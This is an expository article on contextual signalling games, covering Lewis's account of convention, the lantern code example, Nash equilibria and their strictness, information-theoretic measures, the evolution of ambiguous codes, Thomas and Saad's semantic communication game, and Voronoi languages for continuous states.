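# Contextual signalling games: their Nash equilibria and how communication protocols are learned from them

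## What a contextual signalling game is

A contextual signalling game is a mathematical model of communication between two players, a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows something about the world that the listener cannot see. The speaker sends one of a limited set of signals, and the listener has to act on it or work out what the speaker saw. The circumstances around the exchange, called the context, narrow down what a signal can mean. The signals have no meaning at first, and any meaning they acquire comes from how the speaker uses them and how the listener responds.

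Thomas and Saad (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Reasoning Meets Signaling Game for Emergent Semantic Communications*, gave the name "contextual signalling game" to a game from which wireless devices could learn a language of their own. It builds on a game from *Convention* (1969), in which the philosopher David Lewis tried to answer a puzzle that W. V. Quine had raised. People commonly say that words mean what they do by convention, which sounds like an agreement, but nobody remembers agreeing to the rules of English, and the first speakers of any language would have needed a language in which to agree.

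Lewis answered with what he called coordination problems, situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination would suit everybody. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Without needing to meet about it, residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well. On Lewis's account, sending and reading signals is the same sort of coordination problem.

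### Two states, two signals, two acts

The standard illustration is the lantern code of the American Revolution, which was used at Boston's Old North Church on 18 April 1775 (Old North, 2020). Paul Revere had proposed using lanterns to tell riders across the river which way the British troops were moving, "one if by land and two if by sea". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells Lewis's version, in which the church's sexton shows no lantern, one or two because he has three cases to report, including the redcoats staying at home. Without the stay-at-home case, this is the smallest game in which a signal can be useful. The Philosophers' Magazine presents this smaller game as a series of invasions, each equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton can see which is coming, but at first he has no signal that means anything to the colonists.

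In each round, chance picks the state z, land or sea, with probability ½ each. The speaker sees z and shows a signal u, one lantern or two. The listener sees the lanterns but not the troops, and defends either the road, which is right if the troops come by land, or the shore, which is right if they come by sea. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the listener's act is right and 0 if it is wrong. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Because the two players get the same payoff from every outcome, game theorists say they have common interest.

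Players can have a common interest even when payoffs are not limited to 1 and 0. *Communication and Representation* (2020) has a payoff table for three states and three acts in which two of the right acts give each player 5 and the third gives 2, while one act gives 1 even when it is wrong. Both players still rank the outcomes the same way, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

A strategy is a complete plan for one player. The speaker's strategy, s(u|z), gives the probability of each signal in each state. The listener's strategy, l(z|u), gives the probability of each interpretation after each signal. In the lantern game every act suits exactly one state, so defending the road amounts to reading the signal as "land", and the same notation covers acts and interpretations. A speaker strategy and a listener strategy together make a protocol, whether it works well or badly. (*Models of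 symbol emergence in communication* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a pair of strategies that always succeeds.)

Suppose, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, does for his first example, that the speaker always sends different signals in different states and the listener always responds differently to different signals. That leaves two strategies each. The speaker can show one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse; the listener can read one lantern as land and two as sea, or the reverse. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the average payoff is simply the probability that the listener gets the state right:

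average payoff = Σ_z p(z) Σ_u s(u|z) l(z|u)

For the historical code, this is ½ × 1 × 1 + ½ × 1 × 1 = 1. Both players receive the number shown below for each of the four combinations.

| | Listener reads one as land, two as sea | Listener reads one as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker shows one for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker shows two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four protocols are perfect because every state has its own signal and the listener interprets each signal correctly. Lewis called such a protocol a signalling system.

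### Equilibrium, and why the meaning is a convention

A Nash equilibrium is a protocol in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the historical code, the average payoff falls from 1 to 0 if only the sexton swaps his lanterns or only the listener swaps the reading. Any change by one player makes that player worse off, so the equilibrium is strict. The swapped code, two for land and one for sea, is also a strict equilibrium. A speaker using the historical code and a listener using the swapped one are not at an equilibrium, because both get 0 and either could get 1 by switching codes.

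Lewis described equilibrium in terms of regret, as a situation where nobody who learns how the others chose wishes to have chosen differently. He added that an equilibrium need not be good, since everyone might have done better if several people had changed at once. In the lantern game, for example, the sexton and the listener are also at a Nash equilibrium (a pooling one) if the sexton shows one lantern whatever he sees and the listener defends the road whatever the lanterns are, but they are right only half the time.

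The payoffs don't favour the historical code over the swapped one. *Communication and Representation* explains that the speaker's rule takes states to signs, the listener's rule takes signs to acts, and the payoff depends only on which act the two rules together produce in each state. If the lanterns are swapped in both rules, each state still leads to the same act. Skyrms calls this the fundamental symmetry of the game, and it makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional. The number of equally good systems grows quickly, from six with three states and three signals to more than three million with ten of each.

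A convention in Lewis's sense must be more than a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the further conditions: some alternative could have served instead, each person wants the others to conform as well as wanting to conform personally, and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When the players have common interests, a signalling system automatically meets the second condition, because a mistake by either player hurts both equally. Common knowledge is a more demanding condition, and critics have attacked it, but the game itself doesn't require it. Skyrms points out that the framework can accommodate intentions and ideas but works equally well for signallers with no plausible mental life, such as bacteria. The same is true for a pair of machines.

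Because of this symmetry, the players cannot choose between two equally good codes by reasoning about the payoffs. Lewis thought that people settle on a code by agreement, by chance or because one option stands out, and then keep to it because of precedent. Skyrms assumes the worst case, in which no option stands out, and asks whether repeated play alone can lead the players to settle on a code.

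### Measuring what a signal tells the listener

An average payoff measures how often the listener is right, but not how much information the signal had to convey. Researchers usually measure that with three quantities from information theory, all in bits when the logarithm has base 2.

The entropy of the state is the listener's average uncertainty before any signal arrives:

H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log₂ p(z)

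With land and sea equally likely, H(Z) is 1 bit; if three invasions in four came by land, it would be about 0.81 bits.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the listener has the signal. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) introduces it through Alice, who sends letters to Bob over a line on which he may mistake one letter for another. It is the doubt Bob still has, on average, about what Alice sent:

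H(Z|U) = −Σ_u p(u) Σ_z p(z|u) log₂ p(z|u)

H(Z|U) is 0 under a perfect code. If the sexton shows the wrong number of lanterns one time in ten, whichever way the troops come, H(Z|U) is about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount of uncertainty that the signal removes:

I(Z;U) = H(Z) − H(Z|U)

For the sexton who errs one time in ten, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, a little over half of what a perfect signal carries. If the sexton always shows one lantern, the signal carries no information. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) works through the same two-state game and finds that each signal in a signalling system carries exactly one bit, just enough to identify the state.

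Mutual information does not measure whether the listener understands the signal. In the earlier example, the speaker uses the historical code and the listener reads it the wrong way round. The lanterns determine the state completely, so I(Z;U) is a full bit, yet the listener defends the wrong place every time. Skyrms discusses this case and concludes that transmission takes more than a quantity of information in the signal. His test, under common interest, is whether the receiver acts just as he would if he knew the state directly. Someone judging a protocol therefore cannot tell the perfect one from the useless one by measuring only the speaker's side.

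### What context adds

In the lantern game, each signal has to carry its whole meaning, but the meaning of an ordinary word usually depends partly on context. "The bill" is a request for payment in a restaurant and a draft law in a parliament. Suppose a listener hears the two uses equally often. If the listener doesn't know where the speaker is, the phrase leaves one bit of uncertainty about what is meant, so in the notation above H(Z|U) is 1 bit. Knowing the place, which is the context C, provides that missing bit, so H(Z|U,C) is 0.

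In *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) contrasts this with much of animal communication, where each signal has one meaning. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for hawks, leopards and snakes. Human sentences are often ambiguous, and a listener may need to know the speaker's intent and frame of reference to interpret them. Game-theoretic models that Smaldino cites suggest that ambiguity can be useful when clarity takes effort, since a speaker can use the same short word in two settings instead of a longer word in each.

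The saving depends on the listener having the context too. Smaldino describes people who exploit this by signalling their identity in ways that are clear to those who share their background and hardly noticeable to anyone else, which is useful when that identity invites persecution. For an engineer who wants the listener to understand, this dependence is a problem, because if the speaker counts on context that the listener lacks, the listener is missing the bit that the context was supposed to supply.

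### Who studies these games, and for what

Philosophers took up signalling games to explain how meaning could arise without prior agreement. Lewis's account of convention is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026), which argues that a single person can also have conventions, by coordinating with a past or future self. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether signalling games explain language. One objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports is that people understand indefinitely many sentences and can hardly have mastered a separate convention for each. The obvious reply is that conventions fix the meanings of words, and sentences are built from words, but the simple models don't explain this by themselves. Freeborn notes that listeners in standard signalling games fail to interpret the parts of a message separately,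 even when the speaker composes it from parts.

In economics, the best-known early signalling model is Michael Spence's from 1973, in which workers use educational credentials to signal their ability to employers. A good deal of later work concerns strategic communication between people whose interests differ slightly. Biologists use similar models to study alarm calls and courtship displays.

The engineers Thomas and Saad have a more practical interest. They observe that conventional wireless systems focus on delivering bits reliably, not on what the bits mean or what the receiver will do with them. They want future networks to send only what is useful to the receiver. In their setting, the speaker does not know at the start what the listener needs, so the devices have to learn a code.

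The goal is a protocol that the listener understands and that sends no more than the listener needs. These two demands conflict, as a slightly larger lantern game shows. Suppose the sexton can also see whether the troops are many or few, with all four combinations equally likely. The state now has an entropy of 2 bits, and reporting it in full takes four signals. If the riders would do the same thing whatever the numbers, one bit is enough. If the numbers do matter, a sexton who signals only the route leaves the riders to guess them. If a storm has closed the river and everyone knows it, the troops can only come by land, so the sexton doesn't need to signal the route.

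## Writing the game down: states, context and payoffs

To model the storm example, we have to choose the possible states and their probabilities, the number of signals, what counts as context, who sees it, and what each player gains or loses. A code that works perfectly under one set of choices can fail half the time under another.

### States, signals and the prior

The state set lists what the speaker might need to convey. It can be as detailed as the modeller likes, since each of Lewis's states can stand for a larger or smaller group of real situations (O'Connor 2015, *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*). A difference is usually worth keeping only if it affects the payoff, so "many by sea" and "few by sea" can count as one state if the numbers don't matter to the riders. O'Connor, following the philosopher Carlos Santana, applies the same test to ambiguity, calling a signal ambiguous only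 if it covers several states and the players could earn more by telling them apart.

States can also resemble one another. In the lantern game every wrong act earns 0, but if the state is a temperature or a distance, an act that suits a neighbouring state is nearly right.

The speaker can give every state its own signal if there are at least as many signals as states; otherwise, some states have to share one. Engineers have a reason to keep the set of signals small, because a signal from a smaller set takes fewer bits to send.

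The prior gives the probability of each state before any signal arrives. Context is anything that changes these probabilities, and in the simplest models it rules some states out. Adding context splits the prior into p(c), the probability of each context, and p(z|c), the probability of each state within that context. A state may be possible in only one context or in several.

### Four states with two signals

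Suppose the game again has four equally likely combinations of route and numbers, but the weather always leaves just one route open, because either a storm has closed the river or a flood has closed the road. The riders need to know both the route and the numbers. They can work out the route from the weather, so the sexton needs only two signals to tell them the numbers.

| What the sexton sees | Weather | Lanterns | How the riders read them |
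|---|---|---|---|
| Few by land | River closed | One | Few by land |
| Many by land | River closed | Two | Many by land |
| Few by sea | Road closed | One | Few by sea |
| Many by sea | Road closed | Two | Many by sea |

This is an ambiguous system. One lantern stands for two different states, and the weather settles which. The average payoff now sums over contexts as well:

average payoff = Σ_c p(c) Σ_z p(z|c) Σ_u s(u|z,c) l(z|u,c)

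It comes to 1, the same as for a code with four signals. The weather supplies one of the state's 2 bits of entropy and the lanterns supply the other. Two signals are enough because each kind of weather leaves at most two states possible.

The code only has to give different signals to the two states that are possible in the same weather. It can be less tidy than the one in the table, with one lantern meaning "few" when the river is closed and "many" when the road is closed. The sexton can assign the signals in two ways for each kind of weather, which makes four equally good codes.

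### Who sees the context

If both players see the context, their strategies are s(u|z,c) and l(z|u,c), and both can change code with the circumstances.

If only the listener sees the context, the speaker has to follow one rule, s(u|z), in every context. This doesn't hurt the sexton, since troops coming by land already imply a closed river, but a speaker does worse when the same state can occur in several contexts. For example, suppose a listener has to pick out a target from two of three objects, with every pair equally likely and only two signals available. If both players see which two objects are present, they can always succeed. If the speaker sees only the target, two of the three objects have to share a signal, and the listener must guess whenever those two appear together, so the players succeed five times in six.

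If only the speaker sees the context, the listener has to use l(z|u). Riders who don't know the weather can learn from one lantern that the troops are few, but they have to guess the route, so they are right half the time.

A listener in this position can try to infer the context and then read the signal accordingly:

l(z|u) = Σ_c p(c|u) l(z|u,c)

In the lantern code the signal doesn't help with this, because one lantern is equally likely in either weather. If storms closed the river four times out of five, the riders could always assume land and be right 80% of the time. To do better, they would need other evidence about the weather, such as an earlier message.

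The speaker may also be unsure what the listener expects. Brochhagen (2020), in *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, gives each player a private prior over the states, which may differ from the other player's and from the true frequencies. His example has two states, a precise message for each, and a shorter message that is true of both. A speaker who is confident that the listener expects one state uses the short message for that state and the precise message for the other, but a speaker who has no idea what the listener expects uses only the precise messages. Repeated play can align the players' expectations, which makes the short message safer to use.

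Context can help even a listener who cannot take it into account. Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Context-Dependent Communication Under Environmental Constraints*, borrow an example from the philosopher John Searle. "We need to cut it" calls for a mower on a lawn and a knife at a birthday party. If the right tool is the only cutting tool within reach, the speaker can count on the listener to pick it up even if the listener doesn't know the occasion.

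In the three-object case, two signals are enough for the players to succeed every time. Suppose the first signal means "A if present, otherwise B" and the second means "C if present, otherwise B". The listener always follows the signal's order and takes the first object that is present. A speaker who sees which two objects are present can then pick out either of them. B has no fixed name, because the speaker uses the second signal for it when A is present and the first when C is present.

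Główka and colleagues tested this arrangement with small neural networks, using a random set of objects in each round. The listener network scored each object against the signal separately, so it could not use the other objects to interpret the signal. Some speaker networks received only the target, while others also received the other objects. The researchers selected networks for accuracy and, in some conditions, for using a small vocabulary. When the speaker received the context, selecting for a small vocabulary was enough to produce signals that were ambiguous out of context but still allowed near-perfect accuracy. They conclude that the speaker appears to need access to the context, but the listener does not.

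This game and the lantern code meet the same two conditions, although they look like the reverse of each other. The speaker can tell which states the signal has to separate, and something rules out the other states once the signal arrives. In the lantern code, the riders had to know the weather to rule out the other states, while the sexton didn't need to check it separately. Here, the absence of the other objects rules them out for the listener network. An engineer who wants to use fewer signals by relying on context has to make sure both conditions hold.

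### When ambiguity pays

With payoffs of only 1 and 0, the two-lantern code earns the same as a code with four signals, so the payoffs favour neither. In *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling* (2014), Santana set out to explain why communication in nature is almost always imprecise even though the standard models favour perfect precision. He changed the standard game so that more complex signalling strategies reduce payoffs more and the receiver can combine the signal with independent information. In his analysis and simulations, evolution favoured ambiguous signalling because senders exploit what receivers can find out for themselves.

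Mühlenbernd (2021), in *Evolutionary stability of ambiguity in context signaling games*, found that this depends on whose payoff is reduced. His game has four states and two contexts, like the lantern example, but four signals. The speaker may lose a small amount of payoff, ε_s, for being precise, and the listener may lose a small amount, ε_r, for checking the context. For instance, an animal that hears a call meaning "hawk or snake" has to look around before it knows which way to run. The table gives the speaker's average payoff first and the listener's second.

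| | Listener ignores the context | Listener uses the context |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses four signals | 1 − ε_s, 1 | 1 − ε_s, 1 − ε_r |
| Speaker uses two signals | ½, ½ | 1, 1 − ε_r |

Both players want communication to succeed, but they no longer have common interest in the strict sense. The speaker prefers the ambiguous code, which leaves the listener to disambiguate, and the listener prefers the precise one.

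Mühlenbernd asked which of these arrangements is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using it can resist a small number of individuals who do something else. In a game like this one, with separate roles for speaker and listener, an arrangement is evolutionarily stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. The precise code is stable if and only if checking the context lowers payoffs, and the ambiguous code is stable if and only if precision lowers them. If both do, both codes are stable, and if neither does, a population can drift from either to the other. Santana considered only the case where precision lowers payoffs and checking doesn't, which makes the ambiguous code the only stable one. Even in that case, Mühlenbernd argues, the advantage of ambiguity is slight when precision lowers payoffs only slightly, because very few starting points then lead to the ambiguous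 code.

To see what else might evolve, Mühlenbernd allowed every possible strategy, 256 for the speaker and 65,536 for the listener. He ran 8,000 simulations, each with 100 agents who imitated more successful partners. In half the runs, agents copied a partner's speaking and listening strategies together, and about 45.5% of those populations settled on a shared, successful kind of code. In the other half, agents copied the two separately, and about 86.5% did. Under both rules and all four combinations of costs, the most common outcome was a code Santana had not considered, with three signals, one of them ambiguous.

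The partly ambiguous code seems to do well because it works better than the other two when the partner uses a different code. Ignoring costs, an agent that speaks and listens equally often averages a payoff of ¾ when one of the pair uses the precise code and the other uses the fully ambiguous one. An agent with the partly ambiguous code averages ⅞ with a partner who uses either of the other codes. When Mühlenbernd let only these three codes compete, each with costs of 0.01, the partly ambiguous code won from 39.2% of starting points and the others from 30.4% each.

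O'Connor showed that ambiguity can be beneficial even without context. In her model, the state is a point on a line, and the payoff falls as the listener's act gets further from it. The speaker decides how many signals to use, and each one lowers the players' payoff by a fixed amount. With n signals, the best code divides the line into n equal stretches with one signal each, and the listener responds to a signal by choosing the midpoint of its stretch. More signals mean smaller errors, but each additional signal helps less than the one before and lowers the payoff by the same amount, so the best number of signals is finite, however small that amount is.

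One of her examples has 100 states and a payoff of 100 minus the distance. Two signals are best when each costs 5, and five are best when each costs 1. With n signals, the average error on a line of length L is about L/(4n). If each signal costs α, the total of error and signal costs is L/(4n) + nα, which is smallest when n is near √(L/(4α)). For L = 100, that is about 2.2 when α = 5 and 5 when α = 1.

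The two models explain different kinds of ambiguity, so O'Connor doesn't present this as a refutation of Santana. A vervet's hawk alarm covers hawks at every distance, and the listener doesn't need to know the exact state because roughly the same response suits them all. "Dangerous" can describe a rattlesnake or a scheming colleague, which call for different responses, so the listener has to work out from context which kind of danger is meant. A protocol designer can therefore let two states share a signal when confusing them would do little harm, but if the confusion would be a serious mistake, context must reliably separate them.

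### Do people use the ambiguous code?

*The Evolution of Ambiguity in Sender—Receiver Signaling Games* (Mühlenbernd, Wacewicz and Żywiczyński, 2022) compares simulated agents with people on a smaller game with three states, three signals and two equally likely contexts. In the paper's example, the states are three predators that monkeys face, and the contexts are day and night. One predator hunts only by day, another only at night, and the third may attack at any time. The speaker's signal depends only on the predator, while the listener knows the signal and whether it is day or night. The payoffs are again 1 and 0.

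A perfect signalling system uses a different call for each predator, while a perfect ambiguous system uses one call for both the day predator and the night predator and another for the third. There are 54 systems of each kind. The speaker has six possible strategies in either kind, because there are six ways to assign three calls to three predators, and also six ways to choose one call for the day and night predators and a different one for the third. Each speaker strategy produces only four of the six combinations of call and time of day, and the listener must respond correctly to those four. The listener can give any of three responses to each of the other two, so nine listener strategies work with each speaker strategy, and 6 × 9 = 54.

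Mühlenbernd and colleagues found in a formal analysis that ambiguous strategies can transfer information perfectly and be evolutionarily stable. This is clearest in a version with only two signals, where the only two perfect systems are both ambiguous. In both, all four combinations of signal and context occur, so any change by one player causes mistakes. With three signals, the listener can change an unused reading without causing mistakes, so none of the 108 perfect systems is a strict equilibrium in the sense used for the lantern code.

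In simulations of the three-signal game, the two kinds of perfect system were equally likely to emerge. Pairs of people then played the game over multiple rounds to develop their own code. Unlike the simulated agents, people clearly preferred the perfect signalling systems.

People may still rely on context. The payoffs in this game don't penalise a third signal, so the players had no reason to use fewer. Główka and colleagues describe an experiment by Winters and co-workers (2018) in which pairs of people communicated about objects in an artificial language. The signals were largely independent of context when the objects on view were random, but the languages stopped encoding colour when the objects on view always shared a colour and the speaker could see them. A protocol learned by machines may therefore be ambiguous where people would have made it precise, particularly if training doesn't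 favour either.

### Thomas and Saad's game

In the games so far, a single signal passes from speaker to listener and success earns a fixed reward. Thomas and Saad change both. They define their game as (C, W, U, M_s, M_l), where C is the set of contexts, W is the set of states, U is the set of signals, and M_s and M_l are the sets of strategies available to the speaker and the listener.

A state describes an event that the speaker has observed. It is a sequence of entities, each represented by a list of numbers. A context is a label for the set of descriptions possible in a given task, and the sets for different contexts may overlap. The set of states can be infinite, but the speaker restricts the signals to a finite vocabulary.

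The players learn the code through rounds of question and answer. The listener picks a question from a small fixed set, based on the conclusions it needs to reach. Each question concerns one entity and asks for another entity or for a yes or no. The speaker answers from what it has observed and encodes the answer as a signal. The listener adds the answer and its latest guess about the context to its record of the exchange, then asks again. Riders might ask "Are they coming by sea?" and then "Are there many of them?", but they would skip the second question if the answer wouldn't change what they do. Thomas and Saad assume that questions and signals arrive without error during this phase.

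Both players know from the start which states can be described. The listener doesn't know how likely the events are, and only the listener knows what follows from a given state. Only the speaker sees the context, so the listener's strategy combines a guess about the context with a reading of the signal. In the lantern example, a single signal wasn't enough to infer the context, but here the listener can also use the earlier answers.

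Thomas and Saad measure what a state conveys by its effect on the listener's conclusions. Writing y for a conclusion that could follow from the state, their measure of semantic information is:

S(z|c) = Σ_y p(y|z,c) log [p(y|z,c) / p(y)]

This measure compares the probability of each conclusion once the state is known with its probability beforehand. Suppose the riders think it equally likely that they should defend the road or the shore. Learning that the troops are coming by sea raises the probability of "defend the shore" from ½ to 1, which is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Learning the size of the force adds nothing if it doesn't change what they should do. Each answer updates the starting probabilities for the next, so repeating something the listener already knows is worth 0 bits.

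The speaker's objective is to send as little of this information as possible. Its average is:

Σ_z p(z|c) × [Σ_u s(u|z,c) log (s(u|z,c) / p(u))] × S(z|c)

The part in square brackets is the number of bits the signal carries about the state, and S(z|c) weights those bits by how much the state matters to the listener's conclusions. If every state had the same weight, the whole expression would be a constant times the mutual information between state and signal in that context.

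A speaker with no other aim would send the same signal every time, which brings the total to 0. Thomas and Saad prevent this with a constraint:

average of [κ(u) − log l(z|u,c)] ≤ D

Here κ(u) is the cost of producing the signal, and −log l(z|u,c) is the listener's surprisal, which is high when the listener gives the true state a low probability. A listener who is certain of the true state has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one who gives it a probability of ½ has 1 bit. D sets how much cost and surprisal the designer will tolerate.

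If signals are free and surprisal is limited to half a bit, the sexton could use the two-lantern code for riders who see the weather, because their surprisal is 0, but not for riders who don't, because theirs is 1 bit. The strategies available to the speaker therefore depend on how the listener reads the signals, which is why Thomas and Saad look for a *generalised* Nash equilibrium.

Because the speaker minimises the weighted total, a bit about an important state adds more to it than a bit about a trivial one. Only the constraint pushes the speaker to describe important states clearly, and the constraint does not weight states by importance.

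The listener's own objective is to extract as much semantic information as it can. It gains by committing to a definite reading, and the gain depends on how similar the state it reconstructs is to the true one. The similarity is 1 if the same conclusions follow from both states and 0 if they have no conclusions in common. Riders who reconstruct "few by sea" when the truth is "many by sea" get full credit if they would defend the shore the same way in both cases. Calculating the credit requires the true state, which is available in training but not to a listener in use.

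Unlike in Lewis's game, the speaker and the listener therefore maximise different quantities, and success gives them different payoffs. The speaker's objective also depends on what follows from each state. Only the listener knows this at the start, so the speaker has to learn it from the listener's questions.

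## Finding the equilibria and ranking them

A protocol is a Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. One can therefore test a protocol by working out each player's best reply and comparing it with the strategy that player uses. The test doesn't show whether the protocol is good, and the same game often has equilibria of very different quality.

### Best replies

Suppose again that there is no context and that both players earn 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. A speaker who sees state z and sends signal u succeeds with probability l(z|u), so the speaker's best reply is to send a signal that maximizes this probability.

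When the listener hears u, the best reply is to choose the state z that maximises p(z)s(u|z), the probability that z occurs and the speaker then sends u. If several options tie for either player, any of them or any mixture of them is a best reply.

A protocol is therefore an equilibrium if and only if it passes two checks:

- The speaker uses signal u in state z only if no other signal has a higher l(z|u).
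- The listener reads signal u as state z only if no other state has a higher p(z)s(u|z).

Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, proves a version of this test for costly signals, in which the speaker subtracts each signal's cost before comparing. He also shows that the equilibrium is strict if and only if each state has a unique best signal and each signal has a unique best state.

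The same products give the average payoff. A listener who replies as well as possible succeeds with probability

Σ_u max_z p(z)s(u|z)

### Three states and three signals

Suppose there are three equally likely states, 1, 2 and 3, and three signals, A, B and C. In total pooling, the speaker always sends A and the listener reads every signal as state 1, so they succeed one time in three. The speaker cannot gain by switching signals, because the listener reads them all the same way. The listener cannot gain by guessing another state, because all three are still equally likely after A. This is an equilibrium, but it isn't strict, since the speaker could send B instead or the listener could guess state 2 without doing worse.

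How the listener would read B and C matters even though the speaker never sends either signal. If the listener read B as state 2, the speaker could send B in that state and raise the success rate to two in three. "Always send A" is a best reply only if the speaker couldn't raise the success rate by using B or C.

In partial pooling, the signals separate some states but not others. Suppose the speaker sends A in states 1 and 2, and chooses between B and C at random in state 3. The listener reads A as state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and reads both B and C as state 3. The left half of the table gives the joint probability of each state and signal. The right half gives the probability that the listener reads each signal as each state.

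| State | Speaker: A | Speaker: B | Speaker: C | Listener: A | Listener: B | Listener: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The speaker is sending the best signals, since the rows of the right half show that A is best in states 1 and 2, while B and C are equally good in state 3. The listener is also replying as well as possible, since the columns of the left half show that states 1 and 2 tie for A, and state 3 is the only candidate for B and C. The largest entries in the three columns of the left half add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3, which is the success rate. Because of the two ties, this equilibrium isn't strict either.

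The players could succeed every time if they used C only for state 2, but neither can bring this about alone. If the speaker sends C in state 2, the listener takes it for state 3. If the listener reads C as state 2, the players fail whenever the speaker sends C in state 3.

The players can escape this equilibrium if the speaker happens to stop using C. The listener can then start reading C as state 2 without losing anything, and the speaker gains by sending it in that state. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, worked out which protocols are neutrally stable, meaning roughly that a few newcomers with a different protocol cannot do better than the population they join. Such a protocol can use one signal for two states or two signals for one state, but it cannot leave a signal unused while there is a state that the listener never infers.

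### Why the best protocol is an equilibrium

Under common interest, a protocol with the highest possible average payoff is an equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing strategy alone, the other would gain just as much, and the new protocol would earn more than the highest possible average payoff, which is impossible.

The converse fails because an equilibrium only rules out improvements that one player can make alone. In the partial pooling example, both players have to change their strategies to do better.

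Requiring equilibria to be strict removes many of the poor ones. In the standard game without context, a protocol is strict if and only if each state has its own signal and each signal its own state. *How much ambiguity can persist?* credits this theorem to Trapa and Nowak (2000). A signal that covers two equally likely states cannot be part of a strict equilibrium, because the listener does equally well guessing either one. With context, an ambiguous system can also be strict.

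When signals have costs, even the strict equilibria can differ in average payoff. One of Jäger's examples fits the lantern game. Suppose the troops come by land three times in four, and showing two lanterns instead of one reduces each player's payoff by 0.1. With one lantern for land, the average payoff is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.975. With one lantern for sea, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925. Both codes are strict equilibria, but the second has a lower payoff because it uses the extra lantern three times as often.

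The game also has a pooling equilibrium, with a payoff of 0.75, in which the sexton always shows one lantern and the riders always defend the road. If the riders would read two lanterns as "sea" less than one time in ten, the sexton would do worse by showing two, because the second lantern would lower the payoff by more than the chance of being understood would raise it.

### Continuous states and Voronoi languages

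When the state is a temperature, a position or a colour, there are infinitely many states and only a few signals, so most states have to share a signal. In *Voronoi Languages* (2009), Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel worked out the strict equilibria of such games under common interest.

In their model, the state z is a point in a bounded region of ordinary space, such as a line segment or a square. The region must be convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The density f(z) describes how likely the different states are. The listener responds to each signal u with one point of the region, ẑ_u, which serves as the signal's prototype. Both players lose more the further this point is from the true state. If the loss is the squared distance, the average is

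average loss = ∫ ‖z − ẑ_u(z)‖² f(z) dz

where u(z) is the signal that the speaker sends in state z.

The speaker's best reply is to send the signal whose prototype is nearest to the true state. This rule divides the region into one cell per signal, a division called a Voronoi tessellation.

The listener's best reply is to choose the point with the smallest average loss over the cell. For squared distance, that point is the conditional mean, which is the average of the states in the cell. To see why, let m be the mean of a cell and g any other guess. Then

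average of ‖z − g‖² = average of ‖z − m‖² + ‖m − g‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on the guess, and the second is 0 only when g = m. Other losses lead to other estimates. For example, if the loss is the distance itself and the region has at least two dimensions, the best guess is a generalised median.

A Voronoi language is a protocol in which the speaker always picks the nearest prototype and each prototype is the listener's best estimate for its cell. Jäger and colleagues prove that the strict equilibria are exactly the Voronoi languages that use every signal.

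One direction of the proof starts with a Voronoi language. The listener's best estimate for each cell is unique, and so is the speaker's choice, except on the boundaries between cells, where two prototypes are equally near. The boundaries have probability 0, so they don't affect the result. In the other direction, a strict equilibrium must consist of best replies, which makes it a Voronoi language. It must also use every signal, because the listener could interpret an unused signal in any way. Total pooling leaves signals unused, so it is not strict, but it is still an equilibrium if the listener responds to every signal with the mean of the whole region.

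Unlike in the three-state game, an equilibrium here can still be strict when two states share a signal. Payoffs in that game were 1 or 0, so a listener who heard a signal for two equally likely states had two equally good guesses. Here the payoff depends on squared distance, so the listener has a single best guess, which lies between the two states.

Jäger and colleagues also prove that a best protocol exists, that it uses every signal and that it is a Voronoi language. Randomising never helps, because a listener who varies the response to a signal would do better by always giving the average of those responses. But not every Voronoi language is a best protocol, and a square with two signals provides a counterexample.

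### Two signals on a line and on a square

Suppose first that the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the speaker sends one signal below some threshold k and the other above it. The listener's best estimates are the midpoints of the two stretches, k/2 and (1 + k)/2. The speaker's threshold has to lie halfway between these prototypes:

k = ½ × [k/2 + (1 + k)/2] = ¼ + k/2

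The only solution is k = ½, with prototypes at ¼ and ¾. The average loss is 1/48, compared with 1/12 when the listener gets no information and always guesses ½. With n signals, every Voronoi language that uses them all divides the line into n equal intervals, as in O'Connor's model. These languages differ only in which signal is assigned to which interval, so none is better than another.

A unit square has two kinds of Voronoi language with two signals. One cuts the square into two equal rectangles, and the other cuts it along a diagonal into two triangles.

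For the straight split, each rectangle is ½ wide and 1 long. A side of length d contributes an average squared error of d²/12, so the loss is 1/48 + 1/12 = 5/48, or about 0.104. For the diagonal split, the prototypes are the triangles' centres of gravity, at (⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅓). The diagonal is the line of points equally far from both prototypes, so the speaker has no reason to move the boundary. The loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

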